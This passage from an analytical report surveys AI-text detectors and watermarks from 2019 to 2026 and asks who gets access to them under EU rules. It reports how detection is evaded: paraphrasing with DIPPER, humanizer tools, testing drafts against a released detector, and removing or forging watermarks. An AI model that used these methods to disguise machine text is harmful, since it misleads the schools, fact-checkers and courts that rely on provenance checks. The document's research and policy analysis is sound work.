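Fine-tuning is the exception that most favours access to weights. The accuracy of OpenAI's word-counting classifier fell from 92.7% to 70.2% when Clark and colleagues tried it on a GPT-2 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on Amazon reviews. About half of the drop came from the reviews being shorter than the web pages the classifier had trained on. The method that used GPT-2's own probabilities fell only from 81.8% to 76.2%, so it ended up ahead of the classifier. This is a small point in favour of having access to the generator.

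Solaiman and colleagues found that RoBERTa was better at detecting text from fine-tuned models when its training set included text generated with several sampling methods. Pagnoni and colleagues looked for the approach with the best worst-case result, and their findings were less encouraging. Accuracy could fall to 74.2% if the attacker fine-tuned a known generator, and to 64.8% if the attacker trained a new one from scratch.

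A platform is unlikely to have 50,000 confirmed fakes from one fine-tuned model, so a defender has to produce substitutes. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin, which OpenAI had chosen as its partner on this question in 2019, later published a way to do this. *Cross-Domain Detection of GPT-2-Generated Technical Text* (Rodriguez, Hay and colleagues, 2022) considers an adversary who fine-tunes GPT-2 to write fake scientific abstracts, mostly biomedical ones. The defender has no access to that model and fine-tunes another copy of GPT-2 as a surrogate, perhaps on physics papers. The defender then trains RoBERTa on the surrogate's text, and again on a small number of abstracts that an expert has labelled real or fake.

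A few hundred labels were enough for good performance, even when the surrogate generated physics text and the adversary generated biomedical text. The defender never needed the adversary's fine-tuned weights. The test conditions favored the defender in some respects, since both sides used the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 with nucleus sampling and the expert never made a mistake.

The defender did need the weights of ordinary GPT-2 to make the surrogate, but an attacker needs them too, or at least a service that will fine-tune the model on request. If a developer keeps the weights private and offers no such service, outsiders cannot fine-tune the model, and a detector trained on samples covers most of what they can do. Once the weights are public, defenders can download them too. The defender is at a disadvantage when the attacker has a stolen copy or a private replica, because then only the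 attacker can fine-tune the model. Developers can prepare for this by giving a few detection researchers the weights in advance, as OpenAI's partnership agreements allowed.

### False alarms

Even a detector that keeps its 95% accuracy is hard to use alone. The tests above used equal numbers of human and machine texts, but machine-written articles would have been rare on most platforms in 2019. Suppose a platform checks 10,000 articles, of which 100 are synthetic, with a detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It catches 95 of the synthetic articles but also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 human ones, or 495. Only 95 of its 590 flags, about 16%, are correct. With Grover's 92% accuracy, the share falls to about 10%.

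Short texts make this worse. Pagnoni and colleagues found that detection accuracy on nucleus-sampled text from the full GPT-2 fell from 96.4% at 256 tokens to 85.7% at 64 tokens, roughly the length of the longest possible tweet at the time. These detectors are therefore weakest on the short comments that people feared GPT-2 would produce in large volumes.

OpenAI judged that 95% was not accurate enough for a detector to work alone, and wanted platforms to combine it with human judgement and data about accounts. Useful signals include how quickly someone writes and how many accounts share an internet address. The Middlebury team suggested watching for accounts that are flagged several times, which would miss most individual fakes but might still expose the people posting them. None of these methods requires more access to the generator.

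Even a correct flag shows only that a machine wrote the text. Some legitimate sites publish news that software writes from templates, and Zellers and colleagues found such sites in their data. They recommended that platforms keep people involved in decisions, partly because a detector might flag real news.

### Publishing the detector

OpenAI released its detector to help research on detection, and acknowledged that this would also help people evade it. Someone with a copy can test drafts in private and post only those that pass. If the detector catches 95% of drafts, about one in 20 gets through unedited, and generating more drafts costs almost nothing. Editing can be even more effective. Jawahar and colleagues cite an experiment by Wolff in which trivial changes to the text cut the RoBERTa detector's detection rate for machine text from 97% to under 1%.

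A developer that kept the detector on its own computers could limit the number of checks and watch for people testing one draft after another. But then every platform and researcher would depend on that developer to keep the service running and to be honest about its errors. Pagnoni and colleagues argue that developers should publicly release a strong detector with each new generator. That seems reasonable when the generator is public, as GPT-2 was by November, since attackers then have plenty of text to experiment with anyway. It is less clear for a model that is still restricted, since a private detector might stay useful for longer.

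The choice was harder with Grover because the detector and the generator were nearly the same model. A detector built on RoBERTa can help an attacker avoid being caught, but it cannot write fake news. The *Grover* page acknowledged that strong detectors of disinformation "will also be strong disinformation generators". Anyone who received Grover to catch fake news could also use it to write some, which is partly why Zellers had spent time checking applicants.

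## Detecting text from closed chatbots since 2023

OpenAI eventually released GPT-2's weights to the public, but it has never released those of ChatGPT, which it launched in November 2022. At first it also showed nobody the probabilities behind ChatGPT's words. This hurt detectors that use the generator's probabilities. It did much less harm to detectors that learn from samples, since anyone with an account can collect those. By 2026 the best detectors caught nearly all unedited chatbot text of about a page.

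### DetectGPT

Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, proposed a detector that needs no training examples, only the generator's probabilities. When a model writes a passage, its wording tends to sit at a small peak of probability. Swap a few words for reasonable alternatives and the model will usually find the result less likely. People don't choose words by the model's probabilities, so rewording their text can make it either more or less likely. DetectGPT measures the average drop:

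d(x) = log p(x) − (1/k) × [log p(x̃₁) + … + log p(x̃ₖ)]

Here p(x) is the probability of the whole text according to the generator, and x̃₁ to x̃ₖ are k slightly reworded copies. A second model, T5, makes the copies by blanking out pairs of words until about 15% of the text is gone, then filling the gaps. In an invented example, a chatbot's paragraph has a log-probability of −200 and its copies average −215, a drop of 15, while a person's paragraph has a log-probability of −260 and its copies average −261, a drop of 1. The detector adjusts the drop for how much the copies' log-probabilities vary and flags the text if the result passes a threshold.

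The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen machine text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. On fake news articles by GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, DetectGPT reached 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier method of this kind. DetectGPT also worked on German text, where OpenAI's RoBERTa detectors failed completely.

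DetectGPT does not need the model's weights, but it needs a service that returns the log-probability of any text the defender submits, and it must query that service about a hundred times per document. GPT-3's paid interface provided these log-probabilities, but ChatGPT's did not. Accuracy fell when Mitchell and colleagues used one model to score another's text.

### Scoring with a surrogate model

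Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2023) found in *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* that the largest similar model a defender can download is a poor surrogate for a large closed model, though it is the obvious choice. They used DetectGPT's test with 23 models as scorers and 15 as generators, on pools of 300 human and 300 generated texts. OPT-125M, a tiny open model, came within 0.07 AUC, on average, of the generators' scores on their own text. On ChatGPT's text it scored 0.81, while the much larger OPT-6.7B scored 0.58.

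Their explanation is that a large model fits human writing so well that it rates human wording highly too. A small model gives higher scores to text from any model its own size or larger than to human text, so it can detect text from more generators.

An AUC of 0.81 is still far too low for accusing anyone, because a detector can rank texts fairly well on average yet be useless at a strict threshold. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) set DetectGPT to flag 1% of human answers to long questions. It then caught 75% of GPT-2's answers but only 1% of GPT-3.5's, no better than flagging answers at random.

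*Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) made detection with surrogates work much better by dropping the rewording step. At each position in a text, it compares the log-probability of the actual token with the average for tokens drawn from the scoring model's own probabilities. It adds up the differences and divides by their expected spread. Machine text typically scores around 3 and human text around 0. The method needs one pass through the text instead of about a hundred, which made it 340 times faster.

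The table gives AUCs from Bao and colleagues' tests. The surrogate scorer was GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters. The first two columns exclude text that GPT-Neo generated.

| Detector | Four open models, scored by the generator itself | Same four, scored by GPT-Neo | ChatGPT, scored by GPT-Neo | GPT-4, scored by GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
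| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

Fast-DetectGPT with a surrogate model slightly outperformed DetectGPT with the real generator, so a better method made up for the lack of access to the generator. Using the generator's probabilities still removed about two thirds of Fast-DetectGPT's remaining error. At a threshold that flagged 1% of human stories, the surrogate version caught 87% of ChatGPT's stories. The test had only 150 human stories, so 1% means one or two of them. To catch 89% of GPT-4's stories, it needed a threshold that flagged up to 10% of human stories.

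Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, dealt with another weakness, which they call the capybara problem. Ask a chatbot for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist, and the answer will contain some very unlikely words. A detector that hasn't seen the request may take these as a sign of a human author. Their detector, Binoculars, therefore uses two similar open models and computes a ratio:

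B = (how surprising model 1 finds the actual text) / (how surprising model 1 finds model 2's predictions for the same text)

Both quantities are per-token averages on a log scale. A strange topic raises both the numerator and the denominator, so the ratio stays low if a machine wrote the text. Human text averages about 1, and the detector flags anything below roughly 0.9. GPT-4's paragraph on the capybara scored 0.73.

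Binoculars used two versions of Falcon-7B, a freely available model, and was not trained on ChatGPT text. It caught over 90% of the news articles, stories and student essays written by ChatGPT while wrongly flagging 0.01% of human ones. It also caught about 90% of a collection of GPT-4 answers. These were very good results for early 2024, but Hans and colleagues did not test deliberate evasion. Binoculars missed much of the machine text in languages that Falcon handles badly, such as Urdu. It also wrongly flagged the US Constitution, which language models have largely memorised.

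*Glimpse* (2024) describes a way to estimate the probabilities that a proprietary model's interface leaves out, so that Fast-DetectGPT can use the closed model for scoring. This works only while the interface returns some probabilities. Providers have a reason to return fewer, since Carlini and colleagues showed how much of a model outsiders could reconstruct from them.

### Classifiers trained on samples

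OpenAI was better placed than anyone to detect ChatGPT's text, since it had the model's weights, its output probabilities and unlimited samples, but its own classifier performed poorly. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) announced a language model fine-tuned on pairs of human and AI texts on the same topics. The AI texts came from models built by OpenAI and other organisations. On a "challenge set" of English texts, the classifier caught 26% of AI writing and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. OpenAI withdrew it on 20 July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

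Silicon Republic's *OpenAI removes tool* (2023) reported an Australian professor's conclusion that "there's probably no hope for outsiders like Turnitin", a company that sells plagiarism and AI detection. This turned out to be wrong, though it was a natural inference at the time. The 26% probably understates how well OpenAI's classifier worked, because a challenge set may be harder than everyday text. Still, in Krishna and colleagues' tests, the classifier caught only 40.5% of GPT-3.5's long answers at a 1% false alarm rate.

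Outsiders with less access did better. In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Emi and Spero (2024) describe how their company, Pangram Labs, trained its detector. They started with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier. For each one they used in training, they had a language model write a "synthetic mirror" on the same topic and at the same length. For an 80-word, two-star restaurant review, for example, they would ask for another two-star review of that restaurant in about 80 words. This keeps the detector from learning to recognise topics or lengths instead of style.

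Adding random examples stopped helping after about 40,000 per type of text, because most were too easy. So Emi and Spero ran the half-trained detector over the human documents, collected those it wrongly flagged, made mirrors of them, and trained it again. The false positive rate on human text held out from training fell from 2.29% to 0.02%. OpenAI did not explain why its classifier was so weak, but Pangram's results suggest that choosing the right examples can matter more than owning the model that wrote the text.

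None of this requires more than ordinary query access, but the model has to answer the requests. Emi and Spero left Anthropic's Claude out of their first benchmark partly because it rejected so many of theirs. The samples also have to be recent. Bao and colleagues found that the larger of OpenAI's 2019 RoBERTa detectors had an AUC of 0.69 on ChatGPT's text and 0.56, close to guessing, on GPT-4's. A provider that closed accounts for collecting text in bulk, to keep rivals from copying its model, could therefore unintentionally weaken detectors of its text.

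A detector may not need samples from every model. Pangram detected at least 99.6% of text from each of seven open models it had not trained on, at a 1% false alarm rate. These are the company's own figures, and the seven models may well have resembled ones it had trained on, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would detect text from a withheld model with an unusual style.

### Independent audits

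In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), University of Chicago researchers Jabarian and Imas compared three commercial detectors with an open-source one based on RoBERTa. Pangram's error rates were close to zero on medium and long texts. The open-source detector misclassified up to 78% of human text, according to the university's summary of the same title (BFI, 2025). The Decoder reported that GPTZero and Originality.ai did well on longer texts but struggled with very short ones.

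The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of the same three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also tested them on 495 human passages, written before ChatGPT by 99 well-known authors.

| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages missed, plain request | AI passages missed, imitating an author |
|---|---|---|---|
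| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 |

For the last column, Epoch AI showed each model five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style. This takes no technical skill. It evaded detection most often in scientific writing, where Pangram missed a quarter of the passages overall and 48% of Gemini's. Pangram labeled some of the missed passages "mixed", which would at least have alerted a careful reader.

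Articles from real newspapers are messier than test passages. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compares the detectors Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI-written. The detectors gave different labels to 118 articles, and Pangram had labelled 108 of these AI-written. Nobody knows which detector was right, but a newspaper relying on either one should expect some disputes.

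By late 2026 a defender could also ask a chatbot whether a text was AI-written. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave leading models a single document and asked whether a person or an AI had written it. Across 36,427 documents, Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 human texts in English, Carbon flagged one as AI-written and Pangram flagged none. One author works at Pangram Labs, though the results hardly favour its product. GPT-6.1 Sol did about as well as Carbon and cost $27 per thousand documents, compared with $376 for Pangram.

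This partly revives Zellers's idea that strong generators make the best detectors. On a smaller sample, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified who had written the prose 94% of the time, compared with 83% for the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Most of the gap came from mixed cases, such as human text that an AI had polished. On fully AI-written text, the two models scored almost the same, at 96.5% and 95.1%.

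A model can detect text that another model wrote. When Desai and colleagues compared detectors on newly generated stories, the detectors gave higher AI scores to stories by GPT-6.1 Sol than to those by Claude Opus 5.5, and there was little sign that models recognised their own writing. Claude Opus 5.5 could also name the company behind 98% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. These tests needed only ordinary queries, so a defender benefits from access to a strong model but has little need for privileged access to the one that generated the text.

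### Paraphrased text and non-native writers

Krishna and colleagues trained a model called DIPPER to paraphrase whole paragraphs while keeping their meaning. At a 1% false alarm rate, DetectGPT detected 70.3% of GPT-2's original passages but only 4.6% after DIPPER had reworded them thoroughly. Access to the generator doesn't solve this, because DIPPER produced the new wording.

Trained detectors can learn from paraphrased examples. Commercial "humanizer" tools rewrite AI text to avoid detection. In Jabarian and Imas's audit, text rewritten this way evaded detection by GPTZero and Originality.ai, but Pangram remained accurate, according to Tech & Learning's *Some AI Detection Tools Work Well, Others Fail, Says New Research*. Epoch AI did not test humanizers, so it is less clear how well detectors work against newer ones.

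False alarms have been most common for people writing in a second language, whose simpler vocabulary can look machine-like. Hans and colleagues cite a study by Liang and others in which commercial detectors in 2023 flagged 48% to 76% of essays from an English test for non-native speakers. Emi and Spero report no false alarms on 91 such essays, and 0.09% on 5,600 essays by undergraduates at Asian universities. Binoculars correctly classified 99.67% of essays from a forum for English learners, whether or not their grammar had been corrected.

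So the bias is avoidable, but these figures come from the detectors' own developers. Pangram's May 2026 version lowered its false alarm rate on non-native writing, according to *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), which implies that the previous version still wrongly flagged some of it. Epoch AI's clean result for human text is little evidence about students' writing, because the text all came from established writers. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) recommends calibrating and testing detectors separately for non-native writers, because a single threshold produced very different false alarm rates for different kinds of text. This requires more human writing, but no help from AI developers.

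### Searching the provider's records

Krishna and colleagues proposed a defence against paraphrasing that only a provider can run. The provider stores everything its model writes. When someone submits a suspect text, the provider searches for the most similar stored output and flags the text if the similarity exceeds a threshold. The search only compares the text with the model's past outputs, so it doesn't matter how human the writing looks.

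The researchers tested this on a database of 15 million generated passages, with a false alarm rate of 1%. A standard search method that matches words, giving rare ones more weight, found 97.3% of paraphrased book passages and 80.4% of paraphrased Wikipedia passages. It needed passages of about 50 tokens to work well. The Wikipedia figure had been higher, at 90.0%, with one million passages, because a smaller database contains fewer chance matches. ChatGPT was getting about two billion visits a month in 2023, so the test is little evidence of accuracy at full scale. Storage would not have been an obstacle, at an estimated five terabytes a month.

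Repeated paraphrasing also weakens the search. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, cites a 75% drop in detection after five rounds, though the texts may have lost their original meaning by then. If someone runs an open-weight model, no provider has a record to search.

The service poses a considerable privacy risk. Even if it answers only yes or no, an outsider could test guesses about what other people had asked the chatbot to write, such as a resignation letter naming a particular employer. Krishna and colleagues suggest limiting the number of searches and admitting only trusted users, such as teachers, under an agreement, which is a form of vetted access.

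The provider would also have to keep conversations that users want deleted. In 2023, OpenAI kept deleted chats for 30 days to monitor abuse. Krishna and colleagues argue that detection could justify overriding deletion requests under European data protection law. That seems a stretch for catching people who cheat on essays, since the provider would have to store everyone's conversations. Their other suggestion is easier to defend. A provider could keep the record private and search it only when a court needs to know whether its model wrote a particular text. A dated copy of the text is much better evidence than a classifier's output, which is only a probability.

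## Watermarks, 2022 to 2026: who may check for them

A watermark lets a provider identify its chatbot's text without storing everyone's conversations, because the provider can detect the mark in the text itself using only a key. By late 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all marked at least some of their chatbots' text, but very few people outside those companies could check for the marks.

### How a key leaves a pattern

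Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "The weather today was cold and…", where the next word could be "overcast" or "grey". With a watermark, the key and the preceding few words determine the choice, instead of an ordinary random number. Someone with the key can repeat the calculation at every position and see whether the words it favours keep appearing.

The 2023 "green list" scheme has the easiest arithmetic to follow. At each step, the generator uses the key and the previous token to split the vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half. It then slightly raises the score of every green token before drawing the next token. The split changes at each position, so a reader notices nothing.

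A writer who doesn't know the key picks a green token about half the time. In a text of 200 tokens that means about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or √50. Suppose a checker finds 140:

z = (140 − 100) / √50 ≈ 5.7

The count is 5.7 standard deviations above what chance would give. An unmarked text would reach it about once in 130 million tries.

Shorter texts give much weaker evidence of a watermark. If 35 of 50 tokens are green, the proportion is the same as in the 200-token text, but z is only 2.8, and about one unmarked text in 300 would score as high by chance. Editing also weakens the evidence. If someone changes 50 scattered tokens in the 200-token text, each change also alters the split for the next token, so about 100 tokens are no more likely to be green than in unmarked text. The expected number of green tokens drops from 140 to 120, and z again falls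 to 2.8.

Raising some scores changes the model's probabilities and can push it towards a worse word. A smaller boost affects word choice less but leaves a fainter pattern.

### Aaronson's scheme and SynthID-Text

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had already found a way round this cost while working at OpenAI in 2022. As far as he knows, his was the first proposal for watermarking a language model, writes Aaronson, in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*. For each candidate token, the key and the preceding tokens yield a number r between 0 and 1 that looks random. If the model gives the token a probability of p, the generator computes

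r^(1/p)

and writes the token with the highest result. Say "grey" has a probability of 0.6 and an r of 0.5, while "overcast" has a probability of 0.4 and an r of 0.8. Then "grey" scores 0.31 and "overcast" scores 0.57, so the model writes "overcast". In other contexts the values of r are different, and over many of them "grey" wins 60% of the time, just as it would without a watermark.

The checker doesn't need p, which depends on a prompt that the checker has never seen. It recalculates r for each token in the text and adds up −ln(1 − r), which is large when r is close to 1. Unmarked text averages 1 per token. A token that the model chose from two equally likely options averages 1.5, so 200 of them would total about 300, compared with 200 for unmarked text, a difference of seven standard deviations. A token with no real alternative averages 1, as in unmarked text. Real prose contains many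 such tokens, so the watermark's signal is weaker there.

One drawback is that all the randomness comes from the key, so the same prompt can keep producing the same answer. SynthID-Text, the Google DeepMind watermark that Dathathri and colleagues describe, avoids this with a knockout tournament. The generator draws a group of candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities, so likelier tokens appear more often. In each round, the key and the preceding tokens determine a value for every candidate, such as 0 or 1. The generator compares the candidates in pairs, keeps the one with the higher value, and breaks ties at random. The last remaining candidate becomes the next token in the text.

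The candidates come from fresh random draws, so answers to the same prompt still vary. Winners tend to have high values in most rounds. A checker with the key can recalculate those values and see whether their average is higher than chance would produce.

Google tested how watermarking affects quality by sending watermarked answers to some of Gemini's users. Across nearly 20 million responses, the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down did not differ by a statistically significant amount between marked and unmarked answers. These ratings are a crude measure and might miss a subtle change in style, but a test of that size should have caught any substantial drop in quality. In a separate controlled study, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference either.

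Anthropic's watermark for Claude is a version of SynthID-Text. OpenAI developed its own, textGrain, which prepares several adjusted versions of the model's probabilities that average to the original. The key selects one version, and the model makes a fresh random choice from it.

Some writers object to any interference with a model's choice of words. The blogger John Gruber was among the harshest critics of Anthropic's watermark. Aaronson replies that the unmarked original "was only ever a cloud of probabilities", so there was no single best text for the watermark to spoil. He is right about schemes that preserve the probabilities, but Gruber's complaint fits the green list better, because it changes them.

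### What the holder of the key controls

Defenders wanted GPT-2's weights, or at least its outputs, but to check for a watermark they need the key, or someone who will use it for them. Only whoever runs the model can insert the watermark, because it is added while the model generates text. Defenders therefore depend on the provider both to insert the watermark and to make checking for it possible.

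Letting everyone check for a watermark weakens it. Anyone with the key can write text that carries the mark or edit the mark out of existing text. A public checking service keeps the key hidden, but someone with unlimited queries can learn enough from the answers to remove or forge the mark. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), the European Union's guide for AI companies, acknowledges that uncontrolled access to a detector may compromise the mark and requires signatories to protect it in such cases.

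Preventing forgery is probably a better reason for secrecy than preventing removal, because people can remove these watermarks without consulting a detector. Anthropic concedes that a complete rewrite removes Claude's mark, and Aaronson calls removal the main technical drawback of this kind of scheme. Keeping the detector private mostly stops people from confirming that they have removed the mark. A forger, however, could make a student's own essay look machine-written, or make it seem that Claude had written something vile, and a few such cases might discredit every genuine detection.

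But secrecy also harms honest people. *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* (ArentFox Schiff) points out that only the provider can run its own test, so nobody can independently confirm the result. Bray (2026), in *Text Watermarking*, expects providers to offer a checking service unless they decide that "you’re not entitled to do that" or that you haven't paid enough. A writer whom a detector wrongly flags would have to ask the same provider for a second opinion.

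Even a correct detection does not prove that AI wrote the original text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers who use Claude to tidy or translate a release could leave an AI signature on their own work. Light proofreading often leaves too few of Claude's word choices in the text for the watermark to be detected. A translation carries the full watermark even if a person wrote the original, because Claude picks every word.

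### Watermarks that anyone can check

Cryptographers have proposed a way to publish the watermark detector without helping forgers. As in a digital signature scheme, the provider marks text with a private key and publishes a second key that can only check for marks.

In one design, the model writes an opening passage and the provider signs it with a private key. The signature is a string of 0s and 1s, which the provider encodes in the text that follows. For each digit, the model regenerates a short stretch of text until it encodes the right value. Anyone can read the digits back and use the public key to check whether they match the opening passage. Without the private key, nobody can produce a valid signature for a new passage.

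A publicly checkable watermark would let defenders test text without asking the provider, and a writer whose text was flagged could repeat the test. It would not prevent removal, though, and anyone trying to remove the mark could use the public check to see immediately when it was gone. The text must also be long enough, and its wording flexible enough, to encode the whole signature. Predictable passages make this harder, so designers try to compensate with error-correcting codes.

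Anyone can already check files for a mark. Claude and ChatGPT attach a Content Credential, a signed note in the file's metadata that any tool compatible with the open C2PA standard can read. Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* says that the company's own checker runs in the user's browser, so the file never leaves the device. A screenshot or a change of format can remove the note. Plain text has no metadata, so its mark has to be in the wording.

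No watermark is likely to be completely secure. Aaronson cites a result by Barak and others which suggests that, under plausible assumptions, no scheme for language models can be foolproof. He is more hopeful about marking the meaning of a text instead of its exact words, which seems to work in practice but has no theoretical guarantee.

### Open-weight models

The software that runs the model adds these watermarks. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka notes that Claude's watermark needs no retraining or separate model, because it operates only when the model generates text. A company that runs its own model can therefore add one with little extra work. But anyone who downloads a model's weights can run them with ordinary sampling software and get unmarked text.

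DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026), a law firm's account of the European Commission's guidelines, explains that European law requires open-source systems to mark their output like any other system. Providers of components such as models, which are not complete systems, have no direct duty to do so, though the guidelines encourage them to make marking easier for others. A company that builds a chatbot on a downloaded model therefore has to mark the chatbot's text, but someone running the same model at home can leave the watermark out, probably without anyone noticing.

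Researchers have also tried to build watermarks into the weights, where they would survive a change of software. But a person who has the weights can train them further, and someone able to train a comparable model from scratch doesn't need a watermarked one. The guarantees for such schemes therefore assume an adversary with limited knowledge of good text.

A watermark helps least against the most determined propagandists, who can use an open-weight model. It helps more against people who paste text straight from a popular chatbot, who are probably a much larger group.

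### From voluntary marks to a legal duty

OpenAI had a working version of Aaronson's scheme years before it marked any text. His colleague Hendrik Kirchner implemented and tested it, but OpenAI's leaders decided against deploying it. According to Aaronson, they worried mainly that customers would dislike the watermark and switch to a rival without one. He hoped California would solve this by requiring watermarks from everyone, but the state's rule did not cover text.

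Without a mandate, Google announced watermarking for Gemini's app and website in May 2024. It shared the technique freely but restricted access to its detector. In *SynthID Detector*, Kohli (2025) announced a website that would check images, audio, video and text for Google's marks. Early testers could use it first, while journalists, media professionals and researchers could join a waiting list. Aaronson writes that because access was so restricted, the watermark was of limited use to academics, who had been begging him for a way to catch students cheating. He refers most of them to Pangram, which detects AI text without a watermark key.

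Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to ensure that AI-generated audio, images, video and text are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems, while those already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026).

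The Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 June, offers companies a recognised way to comply with the law. According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*, signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies, and can expect more questions from regulators. Anthropic counted about 190 signatories in August, including itself and several other large developers. Their signatures depended on the Commission and member states' representatives finding the Code adequate.

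Signatories have to watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, about 150 English words, and provide a detector free of charge. If the detector is expensive to run, a provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge a reasonable fee for very heavy use. Even then, regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational institutions and civil society groups can run unlimited checks for free.

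The Commission's guidelines exclude source code from the marking duty, so the new marks will be little help in tracing malicious software to the model that generated it.

### Who has the detectors

Anthropic marks text from its supported models worldwide because it has no reliable way yet to confine the watermark to Europe. Anthropic said in August that it would soon offer a detection service, which Aaronson took to mean that anyone would be able to use it. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the service is so far limited to a "private preview" for regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations, EU civil society groups, and selected businesses that have to check marks on their own Claude output. Others can register their interest, and Anthropic plans to widen access over time.

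OpenAI opened a public checker for images in May 2026, which it describes in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). It added audio to the checker on 31 July and extended its marking to text in the EU on 5 October. *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026) reports that the watermark covers text from ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and that business customers elsewhere can turn it on for what they build with OpenAI's models.

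The October extension did not open text checking to the public. OpenAI accepts applications for its text detector from research, academic and similar institutions that study text provenance, how reliable detection is, or how people understand the results. It reviews applications case by case and excludes all other uses. A business that turns on the watermark for its own product doesn't get the detector, so it cannot check that the marks are there.

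Google's position has changed less. Opace, a digital agency that checked Google's pages on 30 October 2026, found that the company's public checking covered images, video and audio but not text.

| Provider | Text it marks | What anyone can check | Who can check text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini app and website | Images, audio and video | Journalists, media professionals and researchers could join a waiting list in 2025 |
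| Anthropic | Supported Claude models, worldwide | Files with a Content Credential | Eligible public-interest groups and selected businesses, in a private preview |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU; elsewhere if a business customer turns it on | Images, audio and PDFs | Approved institutions that study text watermarks and provenance |

### Does restricted access satisfy the duty?

Article 50(2) requires marked content to be detectable but doesn't say by whom. According to DLA Piper, the guidelines treat marking and detection as two separate but linked requirements, and consider a solution effective if it enables people to distinguish AI-generated content. That makes it hard for a company to argue that a detector in its own offices is enough. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

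The Code's general rule is that if the public may see the content, the public gets the detector. It makes an exception for watermarks in free-form text, because these are less reliable and may produce misleading results. A provider may keep such a detector from the general public on three conditions:

1. The restriction goes no further than the detector's lower reliability justifies.
2. Verified experts with a legitimate need still get access. The Code lists regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, "trusted flaggers" (bodies with official status for reporting illegal content), researchers, educational organisations and civil society groups.
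3. The restriction ends once more reliable methods become the state of the art.

*Code of Conduct on the transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), a summary by the Portuguese law firm PLMJ, presents restricting text detectors to specialists as a fixed rule. The Code itself permits this restriction but does not require it, so a provider could open its text detector to everyone.

OpenAI's own figures support the claim of low reliability. OpenAI tested textGrain on answers to 500 prompts in each of the EU's 24 official languages. With the detector set to flag 1% of unmarked text by mistake, it caught 69.0% of marked text in Spanish, the best result, and 42.2% in Romanian, the worst. OpenAI strengthened the watermark in languages where the detector caught less than 60%. Still, the best detectors that need no key do much better on unedited text, and anyone can buy access to them.

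A member of the public who saw "no watermark found" could easily conclude that a person had written the text. At those rates, that conclusion would often be wrong, even if nobody had edited the text. This is a fair reason for caution, though a clear explanation beside each result might prevent much of the misunderstanding.

A watermark has two advantages over a detector such as Pangram. It identifies the provider, and its false alarms depend on the key rather than on a person's prose style, so it should treat people writing in a second language like anyone else. These are good reasons to let a school use a watermark as part of the evidence when deciding whether a student cheated.

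Anthropic's list of eligible groups closely follows the Code's, so its policy as written seems to meet the second condition. Whether it does in practice depends on how many applicants Anthropic approves and how long they wait, and the company has published neither figure. A private preview that approved only a handful of newsrooms would be hard to reconcile with a promise of media access.

OpenAI's list is much narrower than the Code's. A fact-checker who wants to know whether ChatGPT wrote a viral post is one of the Code's named experts, but does not qualify under OpenAI's published terms unless the work counts as research into provenance. The same goes for a school investigating an essay. OpenAI describes its approach as consistent with its commitments, and it may deal with regulators separately. It calls the rollout phased, and its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* says access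 "starts with researchers". Starting with researchers was easier to defend in October than it is now that the transition period for older systems has ended. The policy looks too narrow under the wording of the Code.

Even a fact-checker with access to every detector would have to try them one by one, since each key detects only one company's marks. The Code requires signatories to reduce this burden by 2 February 2027. They can agree on a standard way to send queries, run a shared detector, or add a public signpost to the content showing which detector to use. The Code also requires detectors to issue a signed, dated record of their results on request. A court can use this record to confirm what the detector reported, but a wrongly flagged writer still can't repeat the test.

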